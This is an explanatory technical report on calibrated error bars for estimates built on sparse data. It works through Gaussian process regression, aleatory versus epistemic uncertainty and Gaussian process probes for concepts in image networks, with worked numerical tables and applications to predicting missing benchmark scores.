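# Calibrated uncertainty for interpretability and evaluation estimates built on sparse data

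## What is being estimated, and what sparse data does to it

Interpretability researchers look inside a neural network to find out which concepts it represents, and evaluation researchers give a finished model test questions to find out what it can do. Both often rely on very few observations, but an estimate alone doesn't show how many observations it is based on. Researchers usually address this by reporting an error bar, a range of plausible values, beside the estimate. Probabilistic regression models, most notably Gaussian processes, compute such a range for every estimate they return. These ranges are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that a 90% range contains the true value about 90% of the time.

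### Ten pictures and an empty cell

An *activation* is the vector of numbers that one layer of a neural network computes for one input. A *probe* is a small model trained to read a concept from activations. To train one, researchers run the network on inputs whose correct labels they know, record the activations and fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activation. Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, probed image networks that they had trained on computer-generated scenes of a coloured object in a coloured room. They tested whether a network trained only to report the object's shape and size also represented whether a colour was warm or cool. The probes could learn colour concepts from as few as ten labelled pictures, and this network represented colour well. That makes sense in hindsight, since colour is the only cue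 that separates the object from its background.

Ten pictures are still few for judging a probe. An activation often has hundreds of components or more, and in that many dimensions a flat boundary can separate ten points in general position however they are labeled. So a perfect fit to the ten pictures shows nothing by itself. We need to know how well the probe will classify new pictures, and how much ten labels can tell us about that.

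Evaluation data is also sparse. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a *score matrix* is a table with one row per AI model and one column per benchmark. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) assembled a score matrix from public sources for 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with more than three quarters of its cells empty. Evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take days, so someone who has five scores for a new model may prefer to estimate a sixth than run the benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this approach on 27 models, each time using only older models for comparison. With five known scores, the typical model's median error was 4.83 points, a figure that counts the five known scores as perfect predictions. This is informative as an average, but someone with one particular empty cell needs to know whether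 that cell is easy to predict or, as the paper puts it, "how much should we trust this prediction?"

### Two ways to arrive at 0.5

A point estimate does not show whether uncertainty comes from the concept itself or from a lack of data. Suppose a probe returns 0.5 as the probability that a concept applies to some input. The concept may be fuzzy there, in the way that people disagree over whether an olive is a fruit. Or there may be no labelled input that resembles this one, and 0.5 is the probe's starting value.

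A distribution over the unknown probability p can distinguish these situations. A probabilistic probe starts from a *prior*, a distribution over p that the researcher chooses before seeing any labels. Updating the prior on the labels gives a *posterior*, the distribution over p given the data. Under a flat prior, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With this prior, after k positive and m negative labels for one kind of input, the posterior is a Beta(1 + k, 1 + m) distribution, with mean (1 + k)/(2 + k + m). The mean is 0.5 whether there are no labels, five of each sort, or fifty of each.

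The difference shows up when one splits the variance of the next yes-or-no label:

variance of the label = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The average of p(1 − p) is the variance in the outcome that would remain if p were known exactly. The variance of p is the uncertainty about p that remains after the labels seen so far. The two terms sum to 0.25 whenever the mean of p is 0.5, so the point estimate determines their total but not how much each contributes.

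| Labels for this kind of input | Prior | Mean of p | 95% interval for p | Average of p(1 − p) | Variance of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Flat | 0.5 | 0.03 to 0.98 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 5 yes, 5 no | Flat | 0.5 | 0.23 to 0.77 | 0.231 | 0.019 |
| 50 yes, 50 no | Flat | 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.248 | 0.002 |
| None | Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.042 | 0.208 |

Wang and colleagues used the prior in the last row in their experiments. It is concentrated near 0 and 1, which suits a concept that nearly always either applies or does not. Ignorance makes up five sixths of the initial variance under this prior, compared with one third under the flat prior. The stated amount of ignorance therefore depends on the choice of prior as well as on the data, and the prior matters most where the data are fewest.

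*Aleatory uncertainty* comes from noise or fuzziness in the thing measured, and *epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word. Epistemic uncertainty gives a researcher reason to label more inputs or run another benchmark, but more labels will not sharpen a fuzzy concept.

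Extra data help only if they come from the relevant part of the input space. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a simple example. Inputs come from two regions. In region A the labels are fair coin flips, and in region B every label equals one hidden bit. A learner who samples only region A still has exactly one bit of uncertainty about a label in region B, however many samples it takes, while a single sample from region B removes that uncertainty entirely. If only a small share η of the samples comes from region B, n samples reduce the uncertainty very little on average until n is around 1/η. Similarly, if a probe has been trained only on photographs, another thousand photographs might not reduce its uncertainty about sketches.

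The boundary between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty can also shift when features are added. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap on one feature but separate cleanly with a second, and *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifier uncertainty, likewise notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatory uncertainty. For probes, whether a concept is fuzzy therefore depends on the activations used, and a concept that looks blurred at one layer may be sharp at another. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) objects more broadly that researchers use these two terms for too many different concepts. That seems right for machine learning at large, but the two terms are adequate for deciding whether to collect more data, as long as one specifies which data.

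### The quantity and the next reading of it

An error bar must also refer to a specific quantity. Penn State's *Lesson 8*, a teaching page on regression, distinguishes a confidence interval for the mean response at a given input from a prediction interval for one new observation at that input. In a statistics handout from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, four rats have an average blood sugar of 199. From those four readings, the 95% prediction interval for a fifth rat is 5.6 to 392.4, while the 95% confidence interval for the mean is only about 113 to 285.

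NIST's *Prediction Limits*, a software manual page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has the general formula. Given n observations with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, the interval for the mean of m new ones is

x̄ ± t · s · √(1/n + 1/m)

where t is a multiplier that depends on the chosen level and on n. Collecting more data drives 1/n towards zero but leaves 1/m alone, so with m = 1 the interval never becomes narrower than the scatter of single observations requires. As m grows without limit, the formula turns into the interval for the mean itself. In the earlier vocabulary, an interval for the underlying quantity carries epistemic uncertainty only, and a prediction interval carries the aleatory part as well. A probe makes the contrast stark: a researcher may know almost exactly that p is 0.5 and still have no idea what the next label will be.

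Before putting an error bar on a benchmark score, one must decide whether the score is meant to estimate the model's performance on those particular questions or its ability on questions of that kind. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a score into prediction noise, which comes from a language model answering the same question differently on different tries, and data noise, which comes from the choice of these questions over others that would have served equally well. Suppose a model answers each of 100 true-or-false questions the same way every time and gets 50 right. Its prediction noise is zero, so its score on this test is known for certain, but its scores on fresh draws of 100 questions would vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. An error bar for the model's ability must include that variation, though an error bar for its score on these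 particular questions can ignore it.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that repeated runs can also change a published score by 1 to 3 points, and that a different harness, the software that poses the questions and grades the answers, can change it by more than 5. An interval for a score that a laboratory will publish must be wide enough to allow for this variation, however much data it is based on. How to test an interval also depends on whether it is for ability or for a published score. We can observe only scores, not ability itself, and a narrow interval for ability will miss single noisy scores too often even when it is correct.

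### Uncertainty about a model, and a model's own uncertainty

Much of the research that combines probes with confidence and calibration studies how sure an AI model is of its own answers, which is a different subject from this report's. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes probes that predict, from a forecasting model's activations, whether its final answer will turn out correct. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) fits linear probes to correctness, measured in one version as the share of right answers over 50 tries at the same question. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) uses both linear probes and a prompt that asks the model whether it can answer a question correctly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), linear probes on Gemma 3 27B accounted for up to 39% of the variance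 in the confidence the model expressed in words and up to 58% of the variance in a calibrated measure of its confidence.

All of these measure the model's confidence, and that measurement has its own error. A probe might estimate from the activations that a model is 95% sure of an answer. If the probe was trained on ten examples, that estimate could be far off, and a reader couldn't tell from the number alone.

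With activation oracles, the uncertainty does concern the measurement. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. The oracle is the measuring instrument and the other model is what it measures, so the oracle's confidence in its own answer is also the uncertainty of the measurement. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on target models that had learned a secret word but never wrote it, so every reading had an exact right answer. The oracles named the word correctly in 17% to 65% of samples. In one illustration, an oracle that had to rate its own confidence gave 100% to both a correct answer and an incorrect one. When the researchers instead asked the same question twenty times and counted how often the most common answer came back, the correct answer got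 75% and the incorrect one 10%.

### What an error bar has to do

Error bars should widen where data are sparse, so that readers can tell a supported estimate from a guess. They should also be *calibrated*, which means that their *coverage*, the share of intervals that contain the true value, matches their stated level.

Plausible methods can fail to report more uncertainty when they have less data. Wang and colleagues compared their Gaussian process probe with an ensemble of 100 linear probes, each trained on a random resample of the labelled examples, and used the disagreement among the 100 as the error bar. They flipped labels at random until the true probability of a positive label was 0.5. With eight or more examples, the ensemble still returned probabilities near 0 or 1. Worse, it reported greater certainty with two examples than with larger sets.

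Good average coverage does not rule out this sort of failure. Suppose 100 filled-in benchmark scores each have an interval of plus or minus 10 points. Eighty are in a well-populated part of the score matrix, and their intervals all contain the true score. The other 20 are where data are sparse, and half of their intervals miss it. Overall coverage is 90%, but it is only 50% where data are sparse and readers most need the warning. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the overall figure marginal coverage, and distinguish it from conditional coverage, which has to hold for each kind of input.

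*Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) shows that predicted widths can be pure noise and still pass the average test. Suppose the true values follow a standard normal distribution. The prediction for each case is a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails) centred on zero, and its width is the absolute value of an unrelated random draw from a standard normal. The ratio of two independent standard normal variables follows a standard Cauchy distribution, so the truth falls below each predicted percentile exactly as often as it should. Levi and colleagues therefore require that, among all cases with a stated standard deviation σ, the mean squared error should equal σ². A method that gives every case the same width can still meet this condition if the width matches the overall error, so they also report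 how much the stated widths vary from case to case.

The opposite failure, in which the widths vary correctly from case to case but are all too small, is milder. If every width is half what it should be and the errors are normally distributed, nominal 90% intervals contain the truth only 59% of the time. The widest interval still marks the least certain score, so the intervals remain useful for choosing which benchmark to run next, but they give false assurance to someone using them to justify skipping a benchmark. Doubling every width corrects the coverage, but rescaling can't fix a method that gives every case the same width, because the widths would still be equal.

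## How a Gaussian process produces an estimate with an error bar

A Gaussian process gives each case its own error bar, whose width depends on how strongly the case is correlated with those already observed. Geostatisticians call the method kriging. *Gaussian Process Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, presents it as a simple extension of linear modelling. The standard text is Rasmussen and Williams (2006), *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, and its chapter *Regression* derives the main formulas used here.

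### One reading and one unknown

The smallest case has two numbers, an unknown quantity and a reading related to it. Suppose they are jointly Gaussian, which means that every weighted sum of the two follows a normal distribution. Their means, their standard deviations and the correlation between them then describe them completely. Call the unknown's prior mean μ, its prior standard deviation σ and the correlation ρ. If the reading comes out z of its own standard deviations above its own mean, the unknown has a new mean and a new standard deviation, which *Gaussian Processes*, a textbook chapter written for readers interested in optimization, gives as

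new mean = μ + σρz

new standard deviation = σ√(1 − ρ²)

The reading has no effect when ρ = 0 and determines the unknown value exactly when ρ = 1. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard deviation by only 13%, and halving it takes a correlation of about 0.87. Because z appears only in the first formula, a surprising reading moves the estimate further than an expected one but narrows the error bar by the same amount.

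### The kernel and the posterior

A Gaussian process applies this rule to a whole function f(x). In interpretability, x might be an activation and f(x) the strength of some concept there. The definition requires that the values of f at any finite set of inputs be jointly Gaussian. To specify such a process, a researcher chooses a mean function, which gives the expected value at each input before any data, and a *kernel* k(a, b), which gives the covariance between f(a) and f(b). Broderick (2026), in *Gaussian Processes for Regression*, a set of tutorial slides, notes that software commonly sets the mean function to zero. The slides also list the squared exponential among the most widely used kernels:

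k(a, b) = v² exp(−|a − b|² / 2ℓ²)

Here |a − b| is the distance between the two inputs. The signal variance v² is the prior variance of f at any single input, and the *length scale* ℓ sets how far an observation's influence reaches. The values of f at two inputs one length scale apart have a prior correlation of 0.61. The correlation falls to 0.14 at two length scales and 0.01 at three.

Real observations are noisy, so the usual model adds to each value of f an independent Gaussian error with variance τ², the noise variance. Given n observations, write down the joint Gaussian distribution of those n readings and the unknown value f(x′) at a new input x′. Conditioning on the readings gives the posterior for f(x′), which is again Gaussian:

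posterior mean = cᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ y

posterior variance = k(x′, x′) − cᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ c

- y is the column of n observed values.
- K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between every pair of observed inputs.
- I is the identity matrix, so τ²I adds the noise variance to each diagonal entry of K.
- c is the column of n kernel values between x′ and each observed input, and cᵀ is the same column written as a row.
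- The exponent −1 denotes the matrix inverse.

These formulas assume that the mean function is zero. If it isn't, we subtract its values from the observations before applying the formulas, then add its value at x′ to the resulting estimate.

Rasmussen and Williams suggest picturing the noise-free case as drawing a great many functions from the prior and discarding those that disagree with the data. The formulas give the mean and variance of the remaining functions without any sampling. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the observed values. The posterior variance is the prior variance minus a term for what the observations reveal about f(x′). The matrix inverse corrects for overlap between observations, so that two readings of nearly the same thing do not count as independent evidence.

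The posterior variance measures uncertainty about the underlying value f(x′), so it corresponds to the confidence interval of the previous section. A prediction interval is for the next noisy reading, so its variance also includes τ². If some readings are noisier than others, as with benchmark scores from tests of different lengths, each can have its own noise variance on the diagonal.

### Two readings, worked by hand

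Suppose there are two observations, 1.0 at x = 0 and 1.2 at x = 1. The kernel is squared exponential with v² = 1 and ℓ = 1, the noise variance τ² is 0.1, and the mean function is zero.

The inputs are one unit apart, so the kernel value between them is exp(−0.5) = 0.6065. The matrix K + τ²I has 1.1 on the diagonal and 0.6065 off it. Its inverse has 1.3062 on the diagonal and −0.7202 off it.

At x = 0.5, both observations are half a unit away, so both entries of c are exp(−0.125) = 0.8825. By symmetry, the two observations get the same weight, 0.8825 × (1.3062 − 0.7202) = 0.5171. The posterior mean is 0.5171 × (1.0 + 1.2) = 1.14. The posterior variance is 1 − 2 × 0.8825 × 0.5171 = 0.087, so the standard deviation is 0.30.

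At x = 4, the entries of c are exp(−8) = 0.0003 and exp(−4.5) = 0.0111. The observations have almost no influence at this distance, and the posterior mean is 0.01 with a standard deviation of 1.00. The same calculation at other inputs gives the following table.

| Input | Posterior mean | Standard deviation of f | 95% interval for f | Standard deviation of a new reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 to 1.53 | 0.43 |
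| 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.30 | 0.56 to 1.72 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 0.29 | 0.54 to 1.69 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.78 | −0.96 to 2.11 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.99 | −1.82 to 2.06 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.95 to 1.97 | 1.05 |

The prior makes the estimate at 0.5 higher than either of its neighbours in the table and higher than 1.1, the average of the readings. Functions drawn from this kernel vary smoothly around zero, and one that is well above zero at both 0 and 1 usually peaks between them.

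### What the width depends on

Far from the data, the estimate returns to the prior. The estimate of 0.01 at x = 4 reflects the prior mean of zero that the researcher chose, so it is not evidence that the function is close to zero there. The standard deviation of 1.00 shows that the estimate is a guess. The default mean of zero is therefore a poor choice for benchmark scores, since few people would guess zero for a model they have not tested. Subtracting an average score before fitting makes the estimate return to that average instead.

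If the hyperparameters are fixed, the width of the error bar depends on where the observations lie but not on their values. If the second reading changes from 1.2 to −1.2, the estimate at 0.5 falls to −0.10, but its standard deviation is still 0.30. A researcher can therefore work out how much an observation would narrow the error bars before making it. The drawback is that the error bars don't widen when readings at neighbouring inputs differ sharply, even though such a difference is a reason to doubt that the function is as smooth as the kernel implies.

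Repeating an observation mostly reduces the uncertainty nearby. Suppose all the readings are at x = 0. One reading leaves a standard deviation of 0.30 there, and a hundred reduce it to 0.03. At x = 2, one reading leaves 0.992 and a hundred leave 0.991. Even endless repetition would only reveal f(0) exactly. Since the prior correlation between f(0) and f(2) is 0.135, the formula for one reading then gives a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.135²), or 0.991, at x = 2. A single reading at x = 2 would reduce the uncertainty there far more. Young's two-region example is the extreme case, with no correlation between the regions.

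Error bars on single values don't show how those values vary together. The variance formula extends to several new inputs and also gives the covariances between their values. At x = 4 and x = 4.1, each value has a standard deviation of 1.00, but the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.10. So we know almost nothing about either value, but we do know that they are close together. We need these covariances to compare estimates or to find the uncertainty of their average. If we treated the two values here as independent, we would get a standard deviation of 1.41 for their difference.

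### Fitting the hyperparameters

The example took the length scale, signal variance and noise variance as given. Researchers rarely know these *hyperparameters*, and commonly choose the values that maximize the *marginal likelihood*, the probability density that the model assigned to the observed values before seeing them. It averages over all the functions that the prior allows, in proportion to their prior probability. For a Gaussian process with Gaussian noise its logarithm has an exact formula:

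log p(y) = −½ yᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ y − ½ log |K + τ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

Rasmussen's lecture slides, *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters* (2022), describe the log marginal likelihood as a data-fit term plus a complexity penalty. The first term is strongly negative when the observations are unlike what the prior predicts. The second contains the determinant |K + τ²I|, which measures how widely the prior spreads its probability over possible data sets. A flexible model, such as one with a very short length scale, can produce almost any set of readings, so it assigns little density to the set that occurred. The remaining term in the formula is constant for a given n.

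Because of this penalty, the procedure doesn't simply pick the length scale that fits the data most closely. Rasmussen's slides illustrate that a short enough length scale makes the curve pass almost exactly through the observations but does not give the highest marginal likelihood. In *Regression*, Rasmussen and Williams generate data with a length scale of 1 and compare it with length scales of 0.3 and 3. The marginal likelihood is clearly higher for the true length scale, even after they refit the signal and noise variances for each of the wrong ones.

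The procedure works much less well with two observations. The calculation below uses the readings 1.0 and 1.2, with the signal and noise variances held at 1 and 0.1. The total includes the constant, −1.84.

| Length scale | Data-fit term | Complexity term | Log marginal likelihood | Standard deviation of f at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.11 | −0.10 | −3.04 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.73 | 0.09 | −2.48 | 1.00 |
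| 3 | −0.66 | 0.58 | −1.92 | 0.79 |
| Infinite | −0.68 | 0.78 | −1.73 | 0.22 |

The marginal likelihood keeps rising as the length scale grows, so there is no finite best value. In the limit, f is a constant, and two readings near x = 0 and x = 1 determine it everywhere. Maximizing the marginal likelihood would therefore replace the appropriately high uncertainty at x = 4 with a confident estimate of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.22. Nearly all of the gain between length scales of 1 and infinity comes from the complexity term, since the data-fit term hardly changes. The similarity of the two readings is mild evidence for a long length scale, but maximization pushes the length scale to infinity.

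For the readings 1.0 and −1.2, by contrast, the marginal likelihood approaches its maximum as the length scale shrinks to zero. The standard deviation at x = 0.5 is then 1.00, compared with 0.22 for the agreeing pair. So when a researcher fits the hyperparameters, the observed values do affect the width of the error bar.

Rasmussen's slides describe the complexity penalty as automatic and as a safeguard against overfitting. That seems fair when there is plenty of data. With only a handful of observations, however, the fitted length scale is itself an estimate from sparse data, and the posterior variance doesn't account for the chance that it is wrong. A more cautious method puts a prior on the hyperparameters and averages the predictions over many plausible settings, usually by random sampling. The resulting error bars include the uncertainty about the length scale, but the method requires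 more computation and one more prior to defend. A later section covers the effects of using a wrong length scale.

### Linear regression as a special case

Most probes are linear, so it helps to know what a Gaussian process adds to a linear model. In Bayesian linear regression the function is f(x) = xᵀw, where w is a column of unknown weights with a Gaussian prior of mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. A weighted sum of Gaussian variables is Gaussian, so the values of f at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Their covariance is

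k(a, b) = aᵀ Σ b

This is a linear kernel, and Bayesian linear regression is the Gaussian process that has it. One can also work with the weights directly. If X is the matrix whose columns are the observed inputs, define

A = XXᵀ/τ² + Σ⁻¹

The posterior for w then has covariance A⁻¹ and mean A⁻¹Xy/τ², and the posterior variance of f(x′) is x′ᵀ A⁻¹ x′. These results always agree with the kernel formulas. For example, a straight line whose intercept and slope both have standard normal priors corresponds to the kernel 1 + ab. With the example's two readings, A has rows (21, 10) and (10, 11), and the posterior means are 0.93 for the intercept and 0.24 for the slope. At x = 4, the posterior mean of the line is 1.91 with a standard deviation of 1.43, and the kernel formulas give the same two numbers.

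A has one row per weight and K has one row per observation, so inverting K takes less computation when there are fewer observations than weights. With ten labelled pictures and an activation of a thousand components, K is 10 × 10 and A is 1,000 × 1,000. A researcher who fits a linear probe by ridge regression, which minimizes squared error plus a quadratic penalty on the weights, has already computed the posterior mean for the prior that matches the penalty. To get the error bar, the researcher only needs to apply the variance formula.

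But not every kernel returns the estimate to the prior mean away from the data. Under the linear kernel, function values at distant inputs are strongly correlated, so two readings near the origin reduce the standard deviation at x = 4 from 4.12 to 1.43, and the estimate there follows the fitted line. This uses the data efficiently if the truth is linear, but otherwise the error bar away from the data is too narrow, because the model gave no probability to a curve.

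Rasmussen and Williams also describe the converse, that every valid kernel corresponds to Bayesian linear regression on some set of features computed from x. For the squared exponential kernel, that set is infinite. This is how a Gaussian process with that kernel can represent curves of almost any shape and still have an exact posterior.

### The same algebra for benchmark scores

Nothing in the conditioning step requires a kernel. All it needs is a mean and a covariance for a set of jointly Gaussian quantities. One model's scores on a set of benchmarks can serve as those quantities, with the means and covariances estimated from the scores of other models. Write s for the scores already known, m for their means and C for their covariance matrix. Let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the missing score, and let g be the column of its covariances with the known ones. Then

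estimate = μ + gᵀ C⁻¹ (s − m)

variance = σ² − gᵀ C⁻¹ g

These are the posterior formulas again, with C in place of K + τ²I and g in place of c. Suppose that scores on the missing benchmark average 60 across models with a standard deviation of 10, and that they correlate at 0.9 with scores on a benchmark the new model has taken. If the new model scored 1.5 standard deviations above average on that benchmark, the estimate for its missing score is 60 + 10 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 73.5, with a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − 0.81) = 4.4. With a correlation of 0.5, the estimate would be 67.5 and the standard deviation 8.7.

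The difference is that a kernel gives the covariance between any pair of inputs from a few hyperparameters, while the covariance between two benchmarks has to be estimated from models scored on both. A mostly empty score matrix may contain few such models. The formula treats the estimated covariance as exact, just as it treats a fitted length scale. The benchmark score predictor later in the report builds on this calculation.

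### Error bars from refitting

Other methods obtain an error bar by fitting a model many times and measuring how much the results differ. The *bootstrap* refits the model each time to n observations drawn at random, with replacement, from the n available. Wang and colleagues' ensemble of linear probes was of this kind, and its estimated uncertainty was lower with two examples than with larger sets.

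The two-reading example shows how that can happen. There are four equally likely resamples: the first reading twice, the second twice, and both readings in either order. Computing the posterior mean for each one, with the hyperparameters unchanged, gives estimates whose standard deviation is 0.12 at x = 0.5 and 0.005 at x = 4. The bootstrap therefore gives its smallest error bars where there are no data, because every refit returns to the prior mean of zero at x = 4. The bootstrap is meant for larger samples, but more readings near 0 and 1 would not help at x = 4. Resampling measures how much an estimate would change with a different draw of similar data, so it cannot reveal an error that all the refits share.

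A *deep ensemble* is a set of neural networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starting weights, usually on the same data. The disagreement between their predictions serves as the error bar. Networks that fit the training data equally well can still diverge elsewhere, so the disagreement often grows away from the data. But no formula determines how fast it grows, and networks with the same architecture and training procedure may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

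Ensembles have an advantage with large data sets, because the exact Gaussian process calculation takes a number of steps proportional to n³, where n is the number of training cases. Rasmussen and Williams used an approximation for a robot-arm problem with 44,484 training cases. With ten labelled pictures or 84 models, the exact calculation takes very little computing time. A Gaussian process's assumptions about unobserved regions are also explicit in its kernel, where a reader can inspect and dispute them, while an ensemble's are implicit in the architecture and training procedure.

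## Gaussian process probes for concepts inside a network

The formulas in the previous section require real-valued observations with Gaussian noise, but a probe's labels are yes or no, and the quantity of interest is a probability. Wang and colleagues therefore convert each label into a pair of numbers that Gaussian processes can take as observations. Exact formulas then give a posterior for the probability that a concept applies at any activation, without iterative fitting. But the conversion is approximate, and the user has to choose two of its settings.

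### Turning labels into Gaussian observations

Let p(a) be the probability that an input with activation a has a positive label. The probe starts with a Beta(ε, ε) prior for p(a) at every activation. This prior puts more weight on probabilities near 0 and 1 when ε is below 1, is flat when ε = 1, and puts more weight on probabilities near 0.5 when ε is above 1.

Any Beta variable can be written as a ratio. If t₁ and t₂ are independent and follow the Gamma(α, 1) and Gamma(β, 1) distributions, which take only positive values, then t₁/(t₁ + t₂) follows Beta(α, β). Wang and colleagues replace each Gamma variable with a log-normal variable of the same mean and variance, whose logarithm is Gaussian:

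log t₁ ~ N(log α − v/2, v), where v = log(1/α + 1)

They then let each logarithm vary with the activation and give it a Gaussian process prior. Call the two functions f₁, which rises with evidence for the concept, and f₂, which rises with evidence against it. Their difference f = f₁ − f₂ is also a Gaussian process, and the probability is

p(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−f(a)))

Both functions have constant prior mean log ε − v/2 and prior variance v = log(1/ε + 1), so the *latent function* f has prior mean 0 and prior variance 2v.

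In the Beta model, a positive label changes Beta(ε, ε) to Beta(ε + s, ε), and a negative label changes it to Beta(ε, ε + s). The user chooses the strength s, which must be at least 1. Ordinary Bayesian updating has s = 1. To imitate this update, the probe adds one made-up reading, or pseudo-observation, to each of the two functions. A positive label adds these:

| Function | Pseudo-observation | Noise variance |
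|---|---|---|
| f₁ | log(ε + s) − v′/2 | v′ = log(1/(ε + s) + 1) |
| f₂ | log ε − v/2 | v = log(1/ε + 1) |

A negative label swaps the two rows. The noise variances are added to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, and the usual formulas give the posteriors of f₁ and f₂. The posterior mean of f is the difference of their means, and the posterior variance is the sum of their variances.

The log-normal step distorts the prior most when ε is small. Beta(0.1, 0.1) has 32% of its probability below 0.01, but the Gaussian version has only 2% there. In the Gaussian version, ignorance makes up only about 43% of the initial variance, instead of 83%. Wang and colleagues recommend plotting both densities and adjusting ε until the approximation looks right.

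### The cosine kernel

The kernel has to satisfy k(a, a) = v, because the prior variance must be v at every activation. Wang and colleagues append a constant 1 to each activation and use the cosine of the angle between the extended vectors:

k(a, b) = v (aᵀb + 1) / √((‖a‖² + 1)(‖b‖² + 1))

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a. The paper prints ‖a‖ + 1 in the denominator where this formula has ‖a‖² + 1. That must be a slip, because the derivation relies on k(a, a) = v, which holds for every activation with the squared norm but only for lengths 0 and 1 with the printed version. For an activation of length 10, the printed version would give 9.2v.

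Under this kernel, f₁ and f₂ are each a constant mean plus a linear function of the extended and rescaled activation. The probe is therefore a Bayesian linear probe and, unlike a probe with a squared exponential kernel, can't represent a curved boundary between positive and negative inputs. Wang and colleagues justify this kernel by analogy with the network's next layer, which also starts by computing weighted sums of the activations plus a constant.

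Rescaling removes nearly all information about an activation's length. Two activations with the same direction and lengths of 10 and 20 have a cosine of 0.999 after the extension, so their labels are almost interchangeable as evidence. An input whose activation is ten times longer than that of any labelled example can therefore get a narrow error bar if its direction is close to theirs. If the concept depends on activation length, the probe will miss that dependence.

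The probe has a similar problem with opposite directions. Because it is linear, one positive label at an activation of length 10 makes it predict with high confidence that the concept is absent at the reversed activation, even though no label is nearby. Activations clipped at zero can't point in opposite directions, but the internal vectors of language models can, because they have both positive and negative components.

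### Episteme, alea and judged probability

The probe outputs three numbers for each input. *Judged probability* is the posterior mean of p. *Alea* is the posterior mean of −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), the entropy the label would have if p were known. It ranges from 0 when the label is certain to log 2 (about 0.69) when the label is a fair coin flip, and it corresponds to the average of p(1 − p) in the variance split.

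*Episteme* is meant to measure how much the probe has learned about p. Wang and colleagues define it as the negative entropy of the posterior distribution of p, so it is high when the distribution is concentrated on a few values. It has a minimum, set by ε, but no maximum. Episteme and alea don't sum to a fixed total, so they don't split the uncertainty into shares as the variance formula does.

### The update after one positive label

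The experiments use ε = 0.1 and s = 5. Each function then has prior variance v = log 11 = 2.398 and prior mean log 0.1 − 1.199 = −3.502. A positive label adds an observation of 1.540 with noise variance 0.179 to f₁, and an observation of −3.502 with noise variance 2.398 to f₂.

Let c be the cosine between the labelled activation and a new one. The reading for f₁ is 5.041 above the prior mean, and its weight is 2.398c/(2.398 + 0.179) = 0.931c. The posterior mean of f₁ therefore rises by 4.69c. The reading for f₂ equals its prior mean, so the posterior mean of f₂ stays where it was. Adding the two variances gives

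latent mean = 4.69c

latent variance = 4.80 − 3.43c²

| Cosine | Latent mean | Latent variance | Judged probability | 95% interval for p | Alea | Episteme as defined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.69 | 1.37 | 0.98 | 0.92 to 1.00 | 0.08 | 3.2 |
| 0.7 | 3.28 | 3.11 | 0.91 | 0.46 to 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.35 | 3.94 | 0.81 | 0.18 to 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.80 | 0.50 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.05 |

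The probe correctly returns its prior for an activation at a right angle to the labelled one. More generally, n labels can reduce the variance in at most n directions. With ten labels and activations of a thousand components, a randomly chosen direction lies almost entirely outside the subspace where the labels reduce the variance.

The variance of 1.37 at the labelled activation is too small even by the method's own target. A direct log-normal approximation of Beta(5.1, 0.1) has a latent variance of 0.179 + 2.398 = 2.58, so the probe's standard deviation there is 27% too small. Most of the difference comes from f₂. A positive label leaves the second Beta parameter unchanged, but conditioning the Gaussian process on the accompanying pseudo-observation still halves the variance of f₂.

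### Experiments on image networks

Wang and colleagues ran their controlled tests on 3D Shapes, a collection of computer-generated scenes that vary in floor, wall and object colour (ten values each), object size (eight), shape (four) and orientation (fifteen). They grouped the colours into warm and cool and the sizes into small and large, then trained three convolutional networks. The first classified scenes by shape, size and all three colours (64 classes), the second by shape and size only (eight classes), and the third by the three colours only (eight classes).

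They probed each network for colour and for shape and size, and compared the Gaussian process probe with a linear probe and a support vector machine. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive input scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The Gaussian process probe performed about as well as the alternatives and needed about as many labels, so adding error bars neither reduced nor improved ranking accuracy here. The second network represented colour well, as the first section described. The third represented shape and size poorly, which is consistent with its training, because it never had to tell shapes apart.

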